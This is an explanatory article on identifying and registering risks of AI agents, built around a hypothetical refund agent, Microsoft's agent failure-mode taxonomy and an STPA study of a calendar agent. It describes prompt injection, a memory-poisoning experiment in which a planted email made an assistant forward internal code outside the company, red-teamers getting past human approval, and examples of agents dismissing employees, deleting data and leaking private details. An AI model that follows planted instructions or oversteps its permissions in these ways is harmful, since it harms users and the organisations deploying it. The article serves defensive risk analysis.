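# Failure mode analysis and hazard identification for AI agents: building a risk register of technical, organisational and ecosystem risks

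## What a risk register for an AI agent contains and which methods fill it

A risk register is a list of what could go wrong in an organisation's work. Each entry records how likely the event is, how much harm it would do, what the organisation is doing about it and who is responsible for it. Banks, hospitals and government departments have long kept such lists. Organisations that deploy AI agents now need entries for a new kind of system. An AI agent is a language model run in a software loop in which it plans a step, acts through tools such as a payment service or a mailbox, observes the result and repeats.

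Thinking of a risk is harder than writing it down. Engineers have developed several methods to help identify risks, most of them originally for weapons, chemical plants, vehicles and conventional software.

### The parts of an agent

Most of what a deploying organisation can change in an agent lies outside the model. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian industry department, divides an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The model does the planning. The harness is the program that runs the agent's loop. It turns the model's output into actions, feeds the outcomes back as new input, and can pause for a person's approval. The scaffold is further software that gives the model its tools and often a memory.

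A hypothetical online kitchenware shop uses an agent to handle refunds. The shop rents the model from a supplier. The head of customer service wrote the agent's instructions, which set out the refund policy, allow it to pay claims of up to £200 by itself, and require it to resend a payment order if no confirmation arrives within five minutes. The agent's memory holds notes on earlier conversations. Its tools let it read the mailbox, look up orders and send payment orders to an outside payment company.

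Those tools let an agent act on its mistakes. If a chatbot wrongly tells a clerk that a refund is due, the clerk may still check the order, but an agent that makes the same mistake pays the refund itself. In the agent's loop, each result becomes the input to the next step, and Reid and colleagues note that early errors compound in long tasks. They also cite the International AI Safety Report of 2026, which found that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when an agent fails. Language models also fabricate answers, lose track of long tasks and react to small changes in wording, so an agent may handle a claim correctly one day and wrongly the next.

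An agent's risks depend as much on its permissions as on its model. The same model with read-only access to the order list could embarrass the shop, but it could not pay anyone twice. A register entry such as "the model hallucinates" is therefore too vague to act on. The entry has to describe a particular deployment, including its tools and limits.

### The vocabulary, and one complete row

Suppose the payment company takes eight minutes to confirm a refund on a busy day. After five minutes, the agent follows its instructions and sends the refund order again, so the customer receives the money twice.

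The slow confirmation is a *risk factor*, a condition that makes a failure more likely without being a failure itself. The *failure mode*, the specific way the system fails to do what it should, is that the agent pays the refund for one return twice. The *hazard*, a state that can lead to a loss under unfavourable conditions, is that the customer holds more money than the shop owes and the shop cannot recall the excess. The *loss*, an outcome that stakeholders consider unacceptable, is the money the shop does not get back. The hazard may not lead to the loss, because an honest customer may return the second payment.

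A *threat* is a way someone could cause the harm on purpose. A fraudster who has noticed the delays might time claims for busy days, or might use prompt injection by writing a complaint that contains a sentence the agent treats as an instruction. A *safeguard* makes the failure less likely or limits its consequences. The shop's software could check each return against a ledger of past payments and block a second payment. Some *residual risk* would remain, because a clerk sometimes opens two return numbers for one parcel and the ledger would then show two separate debts.

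Documents use these words differently. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), which reproduces the international vocabulary standard ISO 31073, defines a hazard as a "source of potential harm", so the payment tool could count as one. Its definition of a threat does not require an attacker. Anyone who merges two registers should check which meaning each team used, or some risks will appear twice in the merged list.

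In *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)*, Quinn, Chua and colleagues (2025) offer a twelve-field template for a register entry. They wrote it for the US standards agency NIST to cover cybersecurity risks, but they expect organisations to add or drop fields. They also recommend describing each risk as a scenario that includes its source, the conditions that allow it, the resources it affects and the result. The refund row below adds causes, residual risk and method of discovery to their fields.

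| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| ID | 7 |
| Priority | Moderate |
| Risk description | The payment company confirms a refund late; the agent repeats the payment order; the customer receives the money twice and the shop cannot recall it |
| Category | Payments |
| Causes | Retry rule with no check for earlier payments; nobody compares refunds with returns; slow confirmations from the payment company |
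| Current likelihood | 1 in 200 refunds |
| Current impact | £60 on average, £200 at most |
| Current exposure | £600 a month, at 2,000 refunds a month |
| Response type | Mitigate |
| Response description | Software checks a ledger before each payment; a clerk compares refunds with returns every evening |
| Response cost | £1,500 once, then 15 minutes of a clerk's time a day |
| Expected residual risk | 1 in 2,000 refunds, or £60 a month |
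| Risk owner | Head of customer service |
| Status | Response approved; ledger check in testing; review on 1 March |
| Method of discovery | Fault tree and STPA, second version of the analysis |

The exposure is £600 a month, from ten double payments of £60 each, on the pessimistic assumption that no customer gives the money back. The choice of owner deserves more thought than it usually gets, because in the ISO vocabulary a risk owner has both accountability and authority. The developer who maintains the agent could install the ledger check, but only the head of customer service can lower the £200 limit or give a clerk a new evening task.

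Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, add that a register should document the scope and assumptions of the analysis, the methods behind it and the changes between versions. If the supplier replaces an agent's model, an estimate of 1 in 200 may no longer apply, so readers need to see which model it referred to. Quinn and colleagues suggest keeping this documentation in a separate risk detail record so that the register stays a summary.

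### Identification within ISO 31000

Most organisations that run a register follow some version of the process in ISO 31000, *Risk management* (2018). The standard is guidance, and ISO states that organisations cannot use it for certification. An organisation first sets the scope, context and criteria for judging risks, then identifies, analyses, evaluates and treats them.

In identification, the shop finds the risk and records its description and causes. In analysis, it estimates the likelihood and impact and assesses how well existing safeguards work. In evaluation, it compares the result with its criteria. If it has decided to tolerate £100 a month in mistaken refunds, £600 is too much and it must act. To treat the risk, the shop could stop using the agent for refunds, remove the source of the risk, change the likelihood or the consequences, share the risk through insurance or a contract,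 or knowingly keep it. With the ledger check, the expected loss falls to £60, which is within the limit, so the shop can keep the remaining risk and monitor it.

The standard presents these steps in order but describes the real process as iterative. One reason is that a treatment can introduce new risks. For the refund agent, the ledger check would block the second of two payments owed to a customer who returns two pans in separate parcels under one return number. The team has to add this risk to the register and go back to identification.

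ISO does not prescribe a technique, but notes that severe and highly uncertain events are hard to quantify and that combining techniques generally gives more insight. The five methods below are mainly for identifying risks, though several also help analyse and treat them.

### Five ways to find entries

**Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)** began in the American military in the late 1940s, and the car industry has used it since the late 1960s, according to the engineering society SAE International. An analyst breaks a system into parts and asks how each part could fail to do its job, why it would fail, and what would follow. *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023), a brochure from VDA QMC, the quality centre of the German car industry's association, lists seven steps. The team plans the project and sets its boundaries, breaks the system into elements, and writes down each element's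 function. It then builds chains from cause through failure to effect, rates the risks, assigns actions with deadlines, and documents the measures and whether they worked.

Applied to the refund agent, this yields a long and useful list of failures. The memory can return notes about a different customer with the same name, the order tool can return an outdated record, and the model can misread the policy or invent a clause. But the list depends heavily on what the team writes in the functions column. If the team describes the payment function as "send the order, and send it again if no confirmation arrives", the double refund counts as correct behaviour and is left off the list. It counts as a failure, and is listed, if the description is "pay each return once".

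Engineers at the British chemical company ICI developed the **hazard and operability study (HAZOP)** in the 1960s. A team divides a process into stages, states what should happen at each, and applies a fixed set of guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to find possible deviations. It then looks for each deviation's causes, consequences and existing safeguards.

The shop's intention might be to pay the customer the price of the returned item once, to the card used for the purchase, after the parcel arrives. "No" gives a refund that is never paid. "More" gives the double payment, or a full-price refund on an item bought at a discount. "Other than" gives a payment to a different card, which a thief would want. "Early" gives a payment before the parcel arrives. Much of the method's appeal is that these steps take no special knowledge of language models.

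HAZOP requires that somebody can state the intention. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) selects methods for analysing coding agents inside an AI developer, and sets HAZOP aside partly because the method assumes well-defined stages with a clear design intent. A refund comes fairly close to meeting that assumption, but an instruction such as "keep good customers happy" does not, and many agents have instructions of that kind.

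Bell Laboratories devised fault trees in the early 1960s to study the Minuteman missile's launch control system. The analyst starts with one unwanted event and works down to its causes, joining them with AND where all must occur and with OR where any one is enough.

For the shop, the event at the top is that a customer receives two refunds for one return. This takes a second payment order AND the absence of anything that stops it. The second order can come from a retry after a late confirmation, OR from a customer's reminder that the agent handles as a new claim. Suppose the retry happens in 0.4 per cent of refunds and the mistaken reminder in 0.1 per cent. For events this rare the analyst can simply add the two:

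0.004 + 0.001 = 0.005, or 1 in 200.

At present nothing stops the second order, so that is also the rate of double refunds. If the ledger check would miss one second order in ten, the rate falls:

0.005 × 0.1 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000.

These figures are in the register row, but the second is probably too optimistic. Multiplying is valid only if the check misses as often on busy days as on quiet ones. Confirmations run late on busy days, which is presumably also when hurried clerks open two return numbers for one parcel. Leveson and Thomas (2018) object more generally in *STPA Handbook* that such calculations treat failures as random events that follow a probability distribution, which they think is not true of software and people.

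Nancy Leveson of MIT developed **System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)** in the 2000s, based on the idea that accidents can result from interactions between parts that all work. The STPA handbook's examples include the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, in which no part broke. The lander's software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown, but the landing legs produced false touchdown signals as they unfolded. Engineers could have expected these signals, but the software requirements did not mention them, and the software shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface.

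Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, sets out four steps. The analyst names the losses and hazards and draws the system's boundary. Then comes a control structure, a diagram of who commands whom and what feedback comes back. In the shop, the head of customer service controls the agent through instructions and limits, and the agent controls refunds through payment orders. In the third step the analyst takes each command and looks for the contexts in which it becomes an *unsafe control action*. There are four types:

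- The agent withholds a refund that the shop owes.
- The agent orders a refund while an earlier payment for the same return is still pending.
- The agent orders a refund too early, before anyone has inspected the parcel.
- Someone ends a command too soon or holds it too long. A payment order has no duration, but a suspension of refunds during a fraud alarm does, and lifting it too soon lets the fraud resume.

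The last step is to ask how each of these could happen. In the case of the pending payment, the agent's record shows the return as unpaid because the payment company sends nothing between receiving an order and confirming it. If the company's contract promises confirmation within the hour, the customer can be paid twice even though the company has kept its contract and the agent has followed its instructions. A "pending" message would remove the cause by giving the agent the feedback it lacks, whereas making the agent wait the full hour would delay resending payments that really were lost.

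Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with the older methods, STPA found all the scenarios those methods found and many more, at lower cost. They developed STPA, and their evidence is largely presentations at MIT workshops, so the claim needs some discounting. STPA also depends heavily on judgement. Carlucci and colleagues, who chose it over FMEA and fault trees, say that different analysts would plausibly draw different control structures from the same material. A more modest case for using STPA alongside FMEA seems sound. Slides from INCOSE, the society of systems engineers, assign FMEA to cases where a system is unreliable but not unsafe, STPA to cases where it is unsafe but not unreliable, and both kinds of method to cases where it is unreliable and unsafe.

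**Threat modelling with STRIDE.** Threat modelling begins with an attacker, unlike the methods so far, though they can also find attacks. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised the STRIDE checklist at Microsoft in 1999. The analyst draws how data moves through the system, marks the trust boundaries where it passes from one party's control to another's, and checks each point for six kinds of attack.

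The shop's most exposed boundary is the mailbox, since anyone can write to it. *Spoofing* is a stranger posing as a customer. *Tampering* could mean altering an order record, or planting a false note in the agent's memory so that a later claim looks approved. *Repudiation* covers a customer who denies having received a refund when the shop has no log to prove it. *Information disclosure* would be a message that gets the agent to reveal someone else's address, and *denial of service* a flood of a thousand claims an hour. *Elevation of privilege* takes an unusual form with language models. If a complaint includes the sentence "the manager has approved this refund" and the agent treats it as an instruction, a stranger has gained the manager's authority without breaking into anything.

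### The risk priority number and its replacement

A thorough FMEA can produce hundreds of rows, and the team has to decide where to start. For decades the usual answer was to rate each failure from 1 to 10 on three scales and multiply:

risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

A high detection rating means the team's checks are *unlikely* to catch the problem. The refund agent might send a customer's full order history and home address to a stranger. The team rates this failure 9 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 5 for detection, so it scores 9 × 2 × 5 = 90. The agent's confirmation email might also give the wrong date for the refund's arrival. This does little harm, happens all the time and is fairly easy to spot, so it scores 3 × 10 × 3, which is also 90. A team that works down the list by score would treat a privacy breach and a minor annoyance as equally urgent.

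One problem is that the formula gives the three ratings equal weight. A deeper one is that the ratings are ordinal, meaning that they put things in order without measuring the distance between them. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, and multiplying the ratings only makes sense if it is. Suppose the team relabels its two highest severity levels 15 and 20 instead of 9 and 10. The levels are still in the same order and nothing in the shop has changed, but the privacy breach now scores 150 while the wrong date still scores 90. A ranking that depends on the choice of labels is a poor guide to the risks. The thousand possible combinations of ratings also produce only 120 different scores.

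The register row also multiplies two numbers, but these are real quantities, so ten double payments a month at £60 each do cost £600 a month. The product doesn't show how the losses are spread over time. A single loss of £7,200 every year also averages £600 a month, but might be much harder for a small shop to absorb.

SAE International had already played down score thresholds in its 2009 standard. Ten years later the American and German car industry bodies went further when they merged their FMEA manuals (AIAG, 2019). According to VDA QMC, the merged manual replaces the risk priority number with *action priority*. The team still rates severity, occurrence and detection, but it looks up the combination in a table that gives a high, medium or low priority for action. Severity carries the most weight, then occurrence, then detection, according to PTC, a company that sells FMEA software. The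 two refund failures therefore no longer tie, and the privacy breach ranks higher because its severity is 9.

The table removes the false arithmetic, but the ratings in it are still judgements. Quality Digest (2020) counts the move to qualitative ratings as an advance, since the older manuals tied occurrence to a probability of failure that teams had to supply. For agents, the detection rating may be the weakest of the three. Ziosi and colleagues point out that many safeguards for advanced AI are recent and some have no sustained record in real use. A team that gives its new monitoring software a favourable 2 is mostly guessing, and should record this in the register.

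### Technical, organisational and ecosystem sources

The shop can use a priority to decide what to deal with first, but not who should deal with it. To decide that, it helps to ask where each cause lies and who can remove it.

A *technical* source lies in the model, its instructions, memory, tools or software, or in how these interact. In the refund row, the retry rule doesn't check for earlier payments, which a developer can fix in an afternoon. An *organisational* source lies in the deploying organisation's roles, permissions, procedures, staffing or incentives. Here, nobody at the shop compares refunds with returns, and a manager has to give someone that task. An *ecosystem* source lies among suppliers, shared infrastructure or other parties' agents, beyond what the organisation can fix alone. The payment company's slow confirmations are an ecosystem source because the shop cannot speed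 them up itself, though it can complain, renegotiate or find another company.

So one double refund has technical, organisational and ecosystem causes, and assigning its row to a single category would leave out two of them. It makes more sense to categorise each cause. The ledger check deals with the consequences of a slow confirmation but doesn't make it faster, so the delay will still be there if the shop later gives another agent access to the same payment service.

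This is a working division that no standard prescribes, though parts of it have support in the literature. ISO tells an organisation to identify risks "whether or not their sources are under its control" and notes that organisational factors can be a source of risk. Ziosi and colleagues distinguish hazards, which are harmful in themselves, from sources such as ambiguous decision authority, which do harm only through the way people and systems work together. Reid and colleagues instead sort deployments into three tiers by how much governance the agents share, and banks have their own division of causes.

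The answers to the two questions do not always match. If the model invents a refund policy, the cause is technical, but only the supplier can retrain the model because the shop rents it. The row should record the technical cause, that only the supplier can remove it, and what the shop can do in the meantime, such as having the software check every refund against the written policy before any money moves.

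## Microsoft's failure mode analysis of agents, 2025 and 2026

The kitchenware shop found its failure modes by going through its own refund agent, but an organisation can also begin with a published list. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues, 2025) describes 27 ways AI agents can fail. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find their weaknesses, led the work and calls it a failure mode and effects analysis. The first version appeared in April 2025 and the second in June 2026.

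### How the red team made the list

Bryan and colleagues set the scope of the analysis by first interviewing people outside Microsoft who build agents and agent frameworks. They then worked with groups inside the company, including researchers, security staff, the Office of Responsible AI and product teams with their own agents. They expected failures in five abilities: deciding and acting autonomously, observing the environment, changing it, remembering, and collaborating with other agents.

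The team then tried to make working agents fail, reviewed code and threat models, consulted researchers who were developing new kinds of agent, and read published work on agent security. The resulting list includes both failures that someone had produced and failures that someone expected, but Bryan and colleagues do not mark which are which.

Microsoft presented the list at its release as "grounded in concrete and realistic failures". Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) describes the same version as "largely forward-looking", which seems fairer because only one of the 27 entries, memory poisoning, comes with test results.

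### Safety or security, novel or existing

Bryan and colleagues classify each failure mode as *security* or *safety*, and as *novel* or *existing*. A security failure is a loss of the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A safety failure typically harms users or society, for instance when a biased agent serves one group worse than another. Novel failures, such as those in messages between agents, occur only in agents. Existing failures also affect other AI systems, but agents make them more likely or more harmful.

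| Group | Failure mode | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel, security | Agent injection | An intruder adds ten agents, all set to vote alike, to a system that decides by consensus | The system leans heavily towards one outcome |
| Novel, security | Agent impersonation | A new agent takes the name of the system's security agent | The impostor receives the security agent's work |
| Novel, safety | Harms of allocation | An agent manages calendars for staff around the world, with no rules on priority | Staff outside the US get worse working hours |
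| Novel, safety | Prioritisation leading to user safety issues | A database agent has to add new entries, but storage is nearly full | The agent deletes all the old entries |
| Existing, security | Incorrect permissions | An agent can read personnel data that its users may not see | A user gets the agent to reveal the data |
| Existing, security | Excessive agency | A manager asks for advice about an underperforming employee | The agent dismisses the employee |
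| Existing, safety | Hallucination | A laboratory agent invents a melting point that is too high | The heat damages equipment |
| Existing, safety | Misinterpretation of instructions | A user discussing one record asks the agent to "get rid of it" | The agent deletes the whole table |

A security failure in this sense doesn't need an attacker. The agent that dismisses the employee can do so because somebody gave it access to every function of the personnel system.

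The distinction between novel and existing failure modes is not sharp. Two of the examples end with an agent deleting data that its users wanted to keep, yet one is classed as novel and the other as existing. Loss of organisational knowledge is classed as novel, although Bryan and colleagues call it a kind of overreliance, and people also rely too much on ordinary chatbots. The distinction is still somewhat useful for maintaining a risk register. A company with a chatbot probably has a row for hallucination already, and should rate that risk again once the model can act on false information it generates.

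Bryan and colleagues also define eight general effects, including incorrect decisions, harm to users, loss of trust, loss of knowledge, and attackers using the agent's abilities for their own tasks. They assign the same six effects to all six novel security failures. This is plausible, since a hijacked agent can do almost anything its permissions allow, but it doesn't help an analyst distinguish between those failures. They assign no effects to the 17 existing failure modes, whose entries have a description, a reason why agents raise the risk, and a scenario.

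### Memory poisoning in an email assistant

In memory poisoning, an attacker gets false information or an instruction into an agent's memory, and the agent later acts on it. Bryan and colleagues built an email assistant to test how easily this could happen. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and could answer an email, ignore it or notify its user. It decided for itself what to store in its long-term memory and when to look things up there.

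The researchers sent the assistant one email containing an instruction to forward messages about the company's internal code to an outside address. Thirty ordinary emails followed, ten for each of the three actions. The ten that called for an answer were all about the internal code. The attack succeeded if the assistant forwarded that correspondence to the outside address.

The attack succeeded in four cases out of ten. In the other six, the assistant answered without checking its memory. When the researchers changed the assistant's standing instructions to encourage it to check its memory before every reply, the success rate rose to more than 80 per cent. The assistant kept handling unrelated emails correctly, so its user would have had little reason to suspect anything.

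Ten emails give only a rough estimate. A result of four in ten is compatible with a true rate from about 17 to 69 per cent, and a different model or memory design could behave quite differently. The explanation for the increase is more convincing than the figures, because the failed attacks all failed for the same reason and the new instruction removed it.

A conscientious developer might well add that instruction, because an assistant that forgets to check its notes is unreliable. Here, though, the missed checks had accidentally given some protection against false notes. If the shop told its refund agent to read its notes before every claim, the agent would make fewer mistakes with returning customers, but a false note would affect more payments. The team would have to reassess the memory row whenever it made the agent better at remembering.

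Bryan and colleagues recommend requiring external authentication or validation for every change to the memory, and checking that a retrieved memory is relevant and accurate before the agent acts on it. The first measure seems stronger for a refund agent. The shop could let only its staff and its order system write notes about approvals, and would then not need to limit how often the agent consults its memory.

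### Version 2.0

Microsoft gives four reasons for the June 2026 revision. Open-source agent frameworks such as OpenClaw had spread faster than security specialists were ready for. MCP had become the usual way to connect models to outside tools, and the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities gained 99 entries for MCP-related software in 2025. Agents that operate a computer through its screen had moved from research into production. The red team had also spent twelve months testing deployed agents.

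The new version adds seven failure modes:

- **Agentic supply chain compromise.** A plugin, tool description or prompt template from a third party contains instructions that change the agent's behaviour.
- **Goal hijacking.** Instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent's goal, although the attacker has not fully taken over the agent.
- **Inter-agent trust escalation.** A compromised agent claims an identity or permissions that it doesn't have, and the coordinating agent doesn't check.
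- **Visual attacks on computer-use agents.** Something on the screen looks harmless to a person but carries instructions for the agent.
- **Session context contamination.** Material from early in a long session skews the agent's later steps, none of which looks wrong by itself.
- **MCP and plugin abuse.** An attacker exploits the trust that these protocols place in tool descriptions and servers.
- **Capability or architecture disclosure.** The agent reveals its tools, instructions or approval rules, which helps an attacker plan.

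Microsoft writes that a year of operational data justified all seven new failure modes, but it reports test findings for only two of them. Session contamination was highly effective and hard to detect, and many of the most damaging attacks depended on details that the agent had disclosed. The other findings concern failure modes from the first version. Testers got past human approval more consistently than they exploited any other weakness. They also often succeeded with prompt injection and memory poisoning, and frequently combined the two. Microsoft adds that testing refuted some of its earlier predictions, but doesn't say which.

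These findings are better evidence than interviews, but they don't provide occurrence ratings. Microsoft reports "very high frequency" without giving the number of systems or attempts. Even with those numbers, the rate would describe how often skilled testers succeed in breaking an agent. The shop needs to know how often something goes wrong per thousand refunds, when most customers just want their money back.

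An attacker can exploit all seven additions, and the safety half of the list gained no new category. The shop's double refund, which involves no attacker and an agent that follows its instructions exactly, does not fit well under any of the 27 original or seven new entries.

### What a deploying organisation has to add

Whether the list counts as an FMEA depends partly on the definition. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) reserves ranking for an extended method called FMECA, in which the C stands for criticality, so by its definition an FMEA does not need scores. *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) describes a fuller procedure that, like the car industry's, scores severity, occurrence and detection.

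Bryan and colleagues listed the failure modes thoroughly and partly completed some of the other steps. They used five abilities in place of functions and mentioned some causes in the descriptions. They grouped the mitigations into seven general areas, such as identity and logging, but assigned no owners or deadlines. They did not score any failure mode for severity, occurrence or detection, but they did call indirect prompt injection potentially the most significant failure mode and judge that agent impersonation probably does less harm than agent compromise, which is the closest they came to a ranking.

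Microsoft could hardly have scored its list of failure modes usefully, because the harm from a failure can depend heavily on the deployment. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a later taxonomy, does assign severity ratings, but describes them as illustrative and not empirically validated. In such cases its ratings assume a typical high-stakes deployment, which does not describe a refund agent with a £200 limit.

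The missing functions matter more to the shop than the missing scores, because no general list can specify what the shop's own payment function should do.

The shop would start by striking out what doesn't apply. Bryan and colleagues expect all six novel security failures in multi-agent systems, so a shop with one agent can set them aside until it adds another. Memory poisoning stays, because the refund agent keeps notes on earlier conversations. The row might look like this:

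| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure mode | Memory poisoning |
| Scenario | A stranger's email leaves a false note that certain returns have passed inspection; the agent later pays for parcels that never arrived |
| Causes | The agent can save notes from any email; nobody reviews the notes |
| Existing safeguard | A clerk compares refunds with returns every evening |
| Likelihood | Unknown; the developer will test a copy of the agent |
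| Impact | Up to £200 a claim; £1,000 if five false claims arrive in one day |
| Response | Accept notes about approvals only from staff and the order system |
| Risk owner | Head of customer service |

Only the first line comes straight from Microsoft's list, though the response adapts one of Microsoft's recommendations. The impact depends heavily on how soon the shop detects the false claims. Five a day cost it £1,000 if the clerk notices the missing parcels the same evening, but £30,000 if nobody compares refunds with returns until the end of the month.

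The shop must also decide who responds when something goes wrong. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) describes software that automates this step. It classifies the failures it observes in an agent, rates each by severity, probability and exposure, and routes it to an appropriate response. A person reviews failures in severity classes L1 and L2. The method depends on records from a running agent, which the shop won't have before launch.

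### How far separate teams agree

Until such records exist, the ratings are the team's judgement, and another team might judge differently. Researchers tested this in the hospital and IT department studies below, none of which involved AI agents.

In 2009, two teams at hospitals in the same English NHS trust separately analysed the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (Westgard, 2012) summarises the comparison. Each team found about 50 failure modes, and only 17 were common to both. They did not agree on the five most important. One team's risk priority numbers totalled 1,165 and the other's 4,518. The teams made 26 and 39 recommendations, with nine in common.

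The two teams found about 83 different failures between them, and each missed about 33 that the other found. There were probably more that neither found. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two catches, and the same calculation gives 50 × 50 / 17, or about 147 failures. It assumes that the teams searched independently and that every failure was equally easy to find. The true number is higher if both teams tended to notice the obvious failures, but it may be lower if the two hospitals simply worked differently.

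Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, checked the same analyses against three years of incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of types the teams had foreseen. Seven of the other nine were missed doses. Hospital staff report only a small share of incidents, so the comparison is weak evidence of how often failures occur, but it does show that both teams had overlooked a common and fairly simple failure.

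A shared list would have helped with that, but it does much less to make scores agree. Subriadi and Najwa (2020), in *The consistency analysis of failure mode and effect analysis (FMEA)*, gave two teams of three the same 37 IT risks at an Indonesian ministry. The teams' risk priority numbers correlated at 0.85, but one team rated three risks as very high, while the other gave seven that rating. For two hardware risks, one team gave a detection rating of 10 and the other gave a 1. The correlation rose to 0.94 when the teams used shorter scales and dropped the detection rating. They had scored the same case before, so memory may explain part of the increase.

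Rating detection also caused trouble in proton therapy. Koh, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time gated proton therapy*, measured agreement between staff at a cancer centre in Singapore on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement among three physicists on how detectable the failures in one process were was 0.95, but it fell to 0.39 when the researchers included three radiation therapists' ratings. The physicists' consensus may have reflected their shared training as much as the failures' actual detectability. The equivalent for an agent would be letting its developers rate detection without asking the clerks who see its mistakes.

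In *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA*, Rangel, Studinski and colleagues (2026) had nine physicists from different Canadian cancer centres score 63 failure modes. The physicists never reached full consensus, and detectability again divided them most, but their scores moved closer together after the group rewrote the failure modes as concrete scenarios. With one set of combined scores, the traditional criteria marked 30 failure modes as high-risk, while the newer action priority table marked seven.

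In Microsoft's defence, the company never offered the list as a finished analysis. It calls the second version "a threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist", and asks readers to consider whether each failure can occur in their system, under what conditions, and whether they have a safeguard that would detect or prevent it. Used this way, the list addresses the problem with the two hospital teams, each of which overlooked much of what the other found. Shebl and colleagues likewise think FMEA is useful for getting people to discuss a process together, but advise against relying on it alone.

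The evidence supports this reply for finding risks. For rating them, it suggests that a team should first turn an entry such as "memory poisoning" into a specific scenario, as in the row above, and have people from different jobs score it separately before discussing it. If their scores differ by several points, the register should record the range, because an average would hide the disagreement.

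### Entries with organisational causes

Several of Microsoft's failure modes start with a decision by the deploying organisation, though neither of the taxonomy's two divisions shows this. The taxonomy classifies *incorrect permissions* as a security failure, so a company might well assign it to its security team. In the example, the agent reads raw personnel data and gives its users a list of tasks drawn from it. A user then extracts the data. The agent can't withhold the data for technical reasons, but somebody chose to let users with narrow access use an agent with wide access. Whoever owns the personnel data has to decide whether the agent needs all of it.

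*Excessive agency* has a similar cause. The agent that dismissed an employee had access to the whole personnel system, although its job was to advise managers. Better instructions might make a repeat less likely, but removing the agent's power to dismiss people would prevent one, and nothing useful would be lost if nobody wanted the agent to have that power.

Missing records can also be an organisational failure. Bryan and colleagues describe a company that uses an agent to help set annual rewards. Employees sue for discrimination, and the company can't explain the decisions because it never had the agent log them. A developer can turn on logging quickly, but a manager has to decide in advance which decisions the company may need to justify and how long to keep the evidence.

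*Organisational knowledge loss* is the hardest of these to enter in a risk register, because nothing visibly fails until late. In Bryan and colleagues' scenario, a company hands its financial record-keeping to an agent. When the agent's supplier goes out of business, nobody at the company knows how to produce the accounts. The supplier's collapse is an ecosystem cause that the company could not have prevented, but the loss of skill is organisational and had been building up for as long as the agent worked well.

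The refund shop could face the same thing after two good years, when the clerks who used to handle refunds have left. One safeguard is to have staff process refunds by hand one day a month. This is a little slower and easy to cut from a budget, so the row needs an owner with the authority to keep it. It would also help with human approval, because a clerk who has never worked out a refund is less likely to notice when the agent gets one wrong. Bryan and colleagues note that people who have lost the relevant knowledge may be unable to give meaningful consent to what an agent proposes.

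## Hazard analysis of a calendar agent with STPA

STPA is meant to find harm like the shop's double refund, which a published list of failure modes can easily miss. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to a hypothetical agent that manages a user's calendar.

The agent has one tool that lists events with all their details, one that changes an event, and one that sends an email. After each edit to the calendar, it looks for clashes and resolves them. In the example, the user adds an event called "STD treatment appointment" from 12 to 1 the next day, which clashes with a one-hour work meeting with Bob. The agent asks whether to move the meeting to 3 pm, and the user agrees. The agent then emails the user's colleagues about the change and reveals details of the medical appointment.

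No tool malfunctioned and nobody attacked the agent. The user approved the change, but the agent had asked about the meeting time, not the wording of the email.

### From stakeholders to enforceable rules

Doshi and colleagues first identify the stakeholders, who are the user and, indirectly, the other people attending the events. They list what each group values and define a corresponding loss for each value. Then they look for behaviour that could cause these losses, decide which losses are important enough to address, and write requirements for those.

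| Step | User | Other attendees |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Privacy | Timely communication |
| Loss | Private information leaks | News of a change arrives late |
| Hazardous behaviour | The agent puts private information in an email | The agent changes an event without promptly telling them |
| Requirement | Notices give only the essential details of the event, and no private information such as personal reasons for the change, unless the user explicitly authorises it | The agent promptly notifies all other attendees whenever it updates an event |
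| Specification | The details of an event are private to anyone not attending it, and information derived from them is at least as private; no email may contain data that is private to its recipient | One email to every attendee directly follows each update |

The paper leaves the hazardous behaviour in the last column implicit, but it follows from the requirement.

A language model can try to follow the requirements, but ordinary software can't check them, because it can't tell what counts as a personal reason. The first specification replaces that judgement with a check of the guest list. Bob isn't attending the medical appointment, so its title must not reach him, whether or not anyone has noticed that it is sensitive. The common alternative is a second language model that reads outgoing emails. That model would have to recognise sensitive titles, and Doshi and colleagues point out that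 it could also block harmless messages.

The specification doesn't cover the whole requirement, though. If the user tells the agent in conversation "I'm at the clinic at noon", the rule as written doesn't protect this personal reason because it isn't a detail of any event.

The rule can also be too strict. The agent reads the appointment and the meeting together, so anything it writes afterwards arguably derives from both, and a literal reading of the rule would stop every email. As one remedy, Doshi and colleagues suggest hiding unrelated events before the agent writes, so that it sees only the meeting with Bob and the new time.

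### Unsafe control actions

The table below applies STPA's four types of unsafe control action to two of the agent's commands. Its entries are illustrative and do not come from Doshi and colleagues' paper, which doesn't go through the four types or draw a control structure.

| Type | Send email | Update event |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | The agent moves the meeting but doesn't tell Bob, who turns up at noon | The agent leaves the clash in place after the user has agreed to the move |
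| Given, but unsafe | The agent names the medical appointment in its email to Bob | The agent moves the medical appointment, though the clinic is expecting the user at noon |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The agent announces 3 pm before the calendar has accepted the change | The agent moves the meeting before the user has agreed |
| Stopped too soon or held too long | The agent stops after telling three of five attendees | The agent applies a change meant for one week to every later week |

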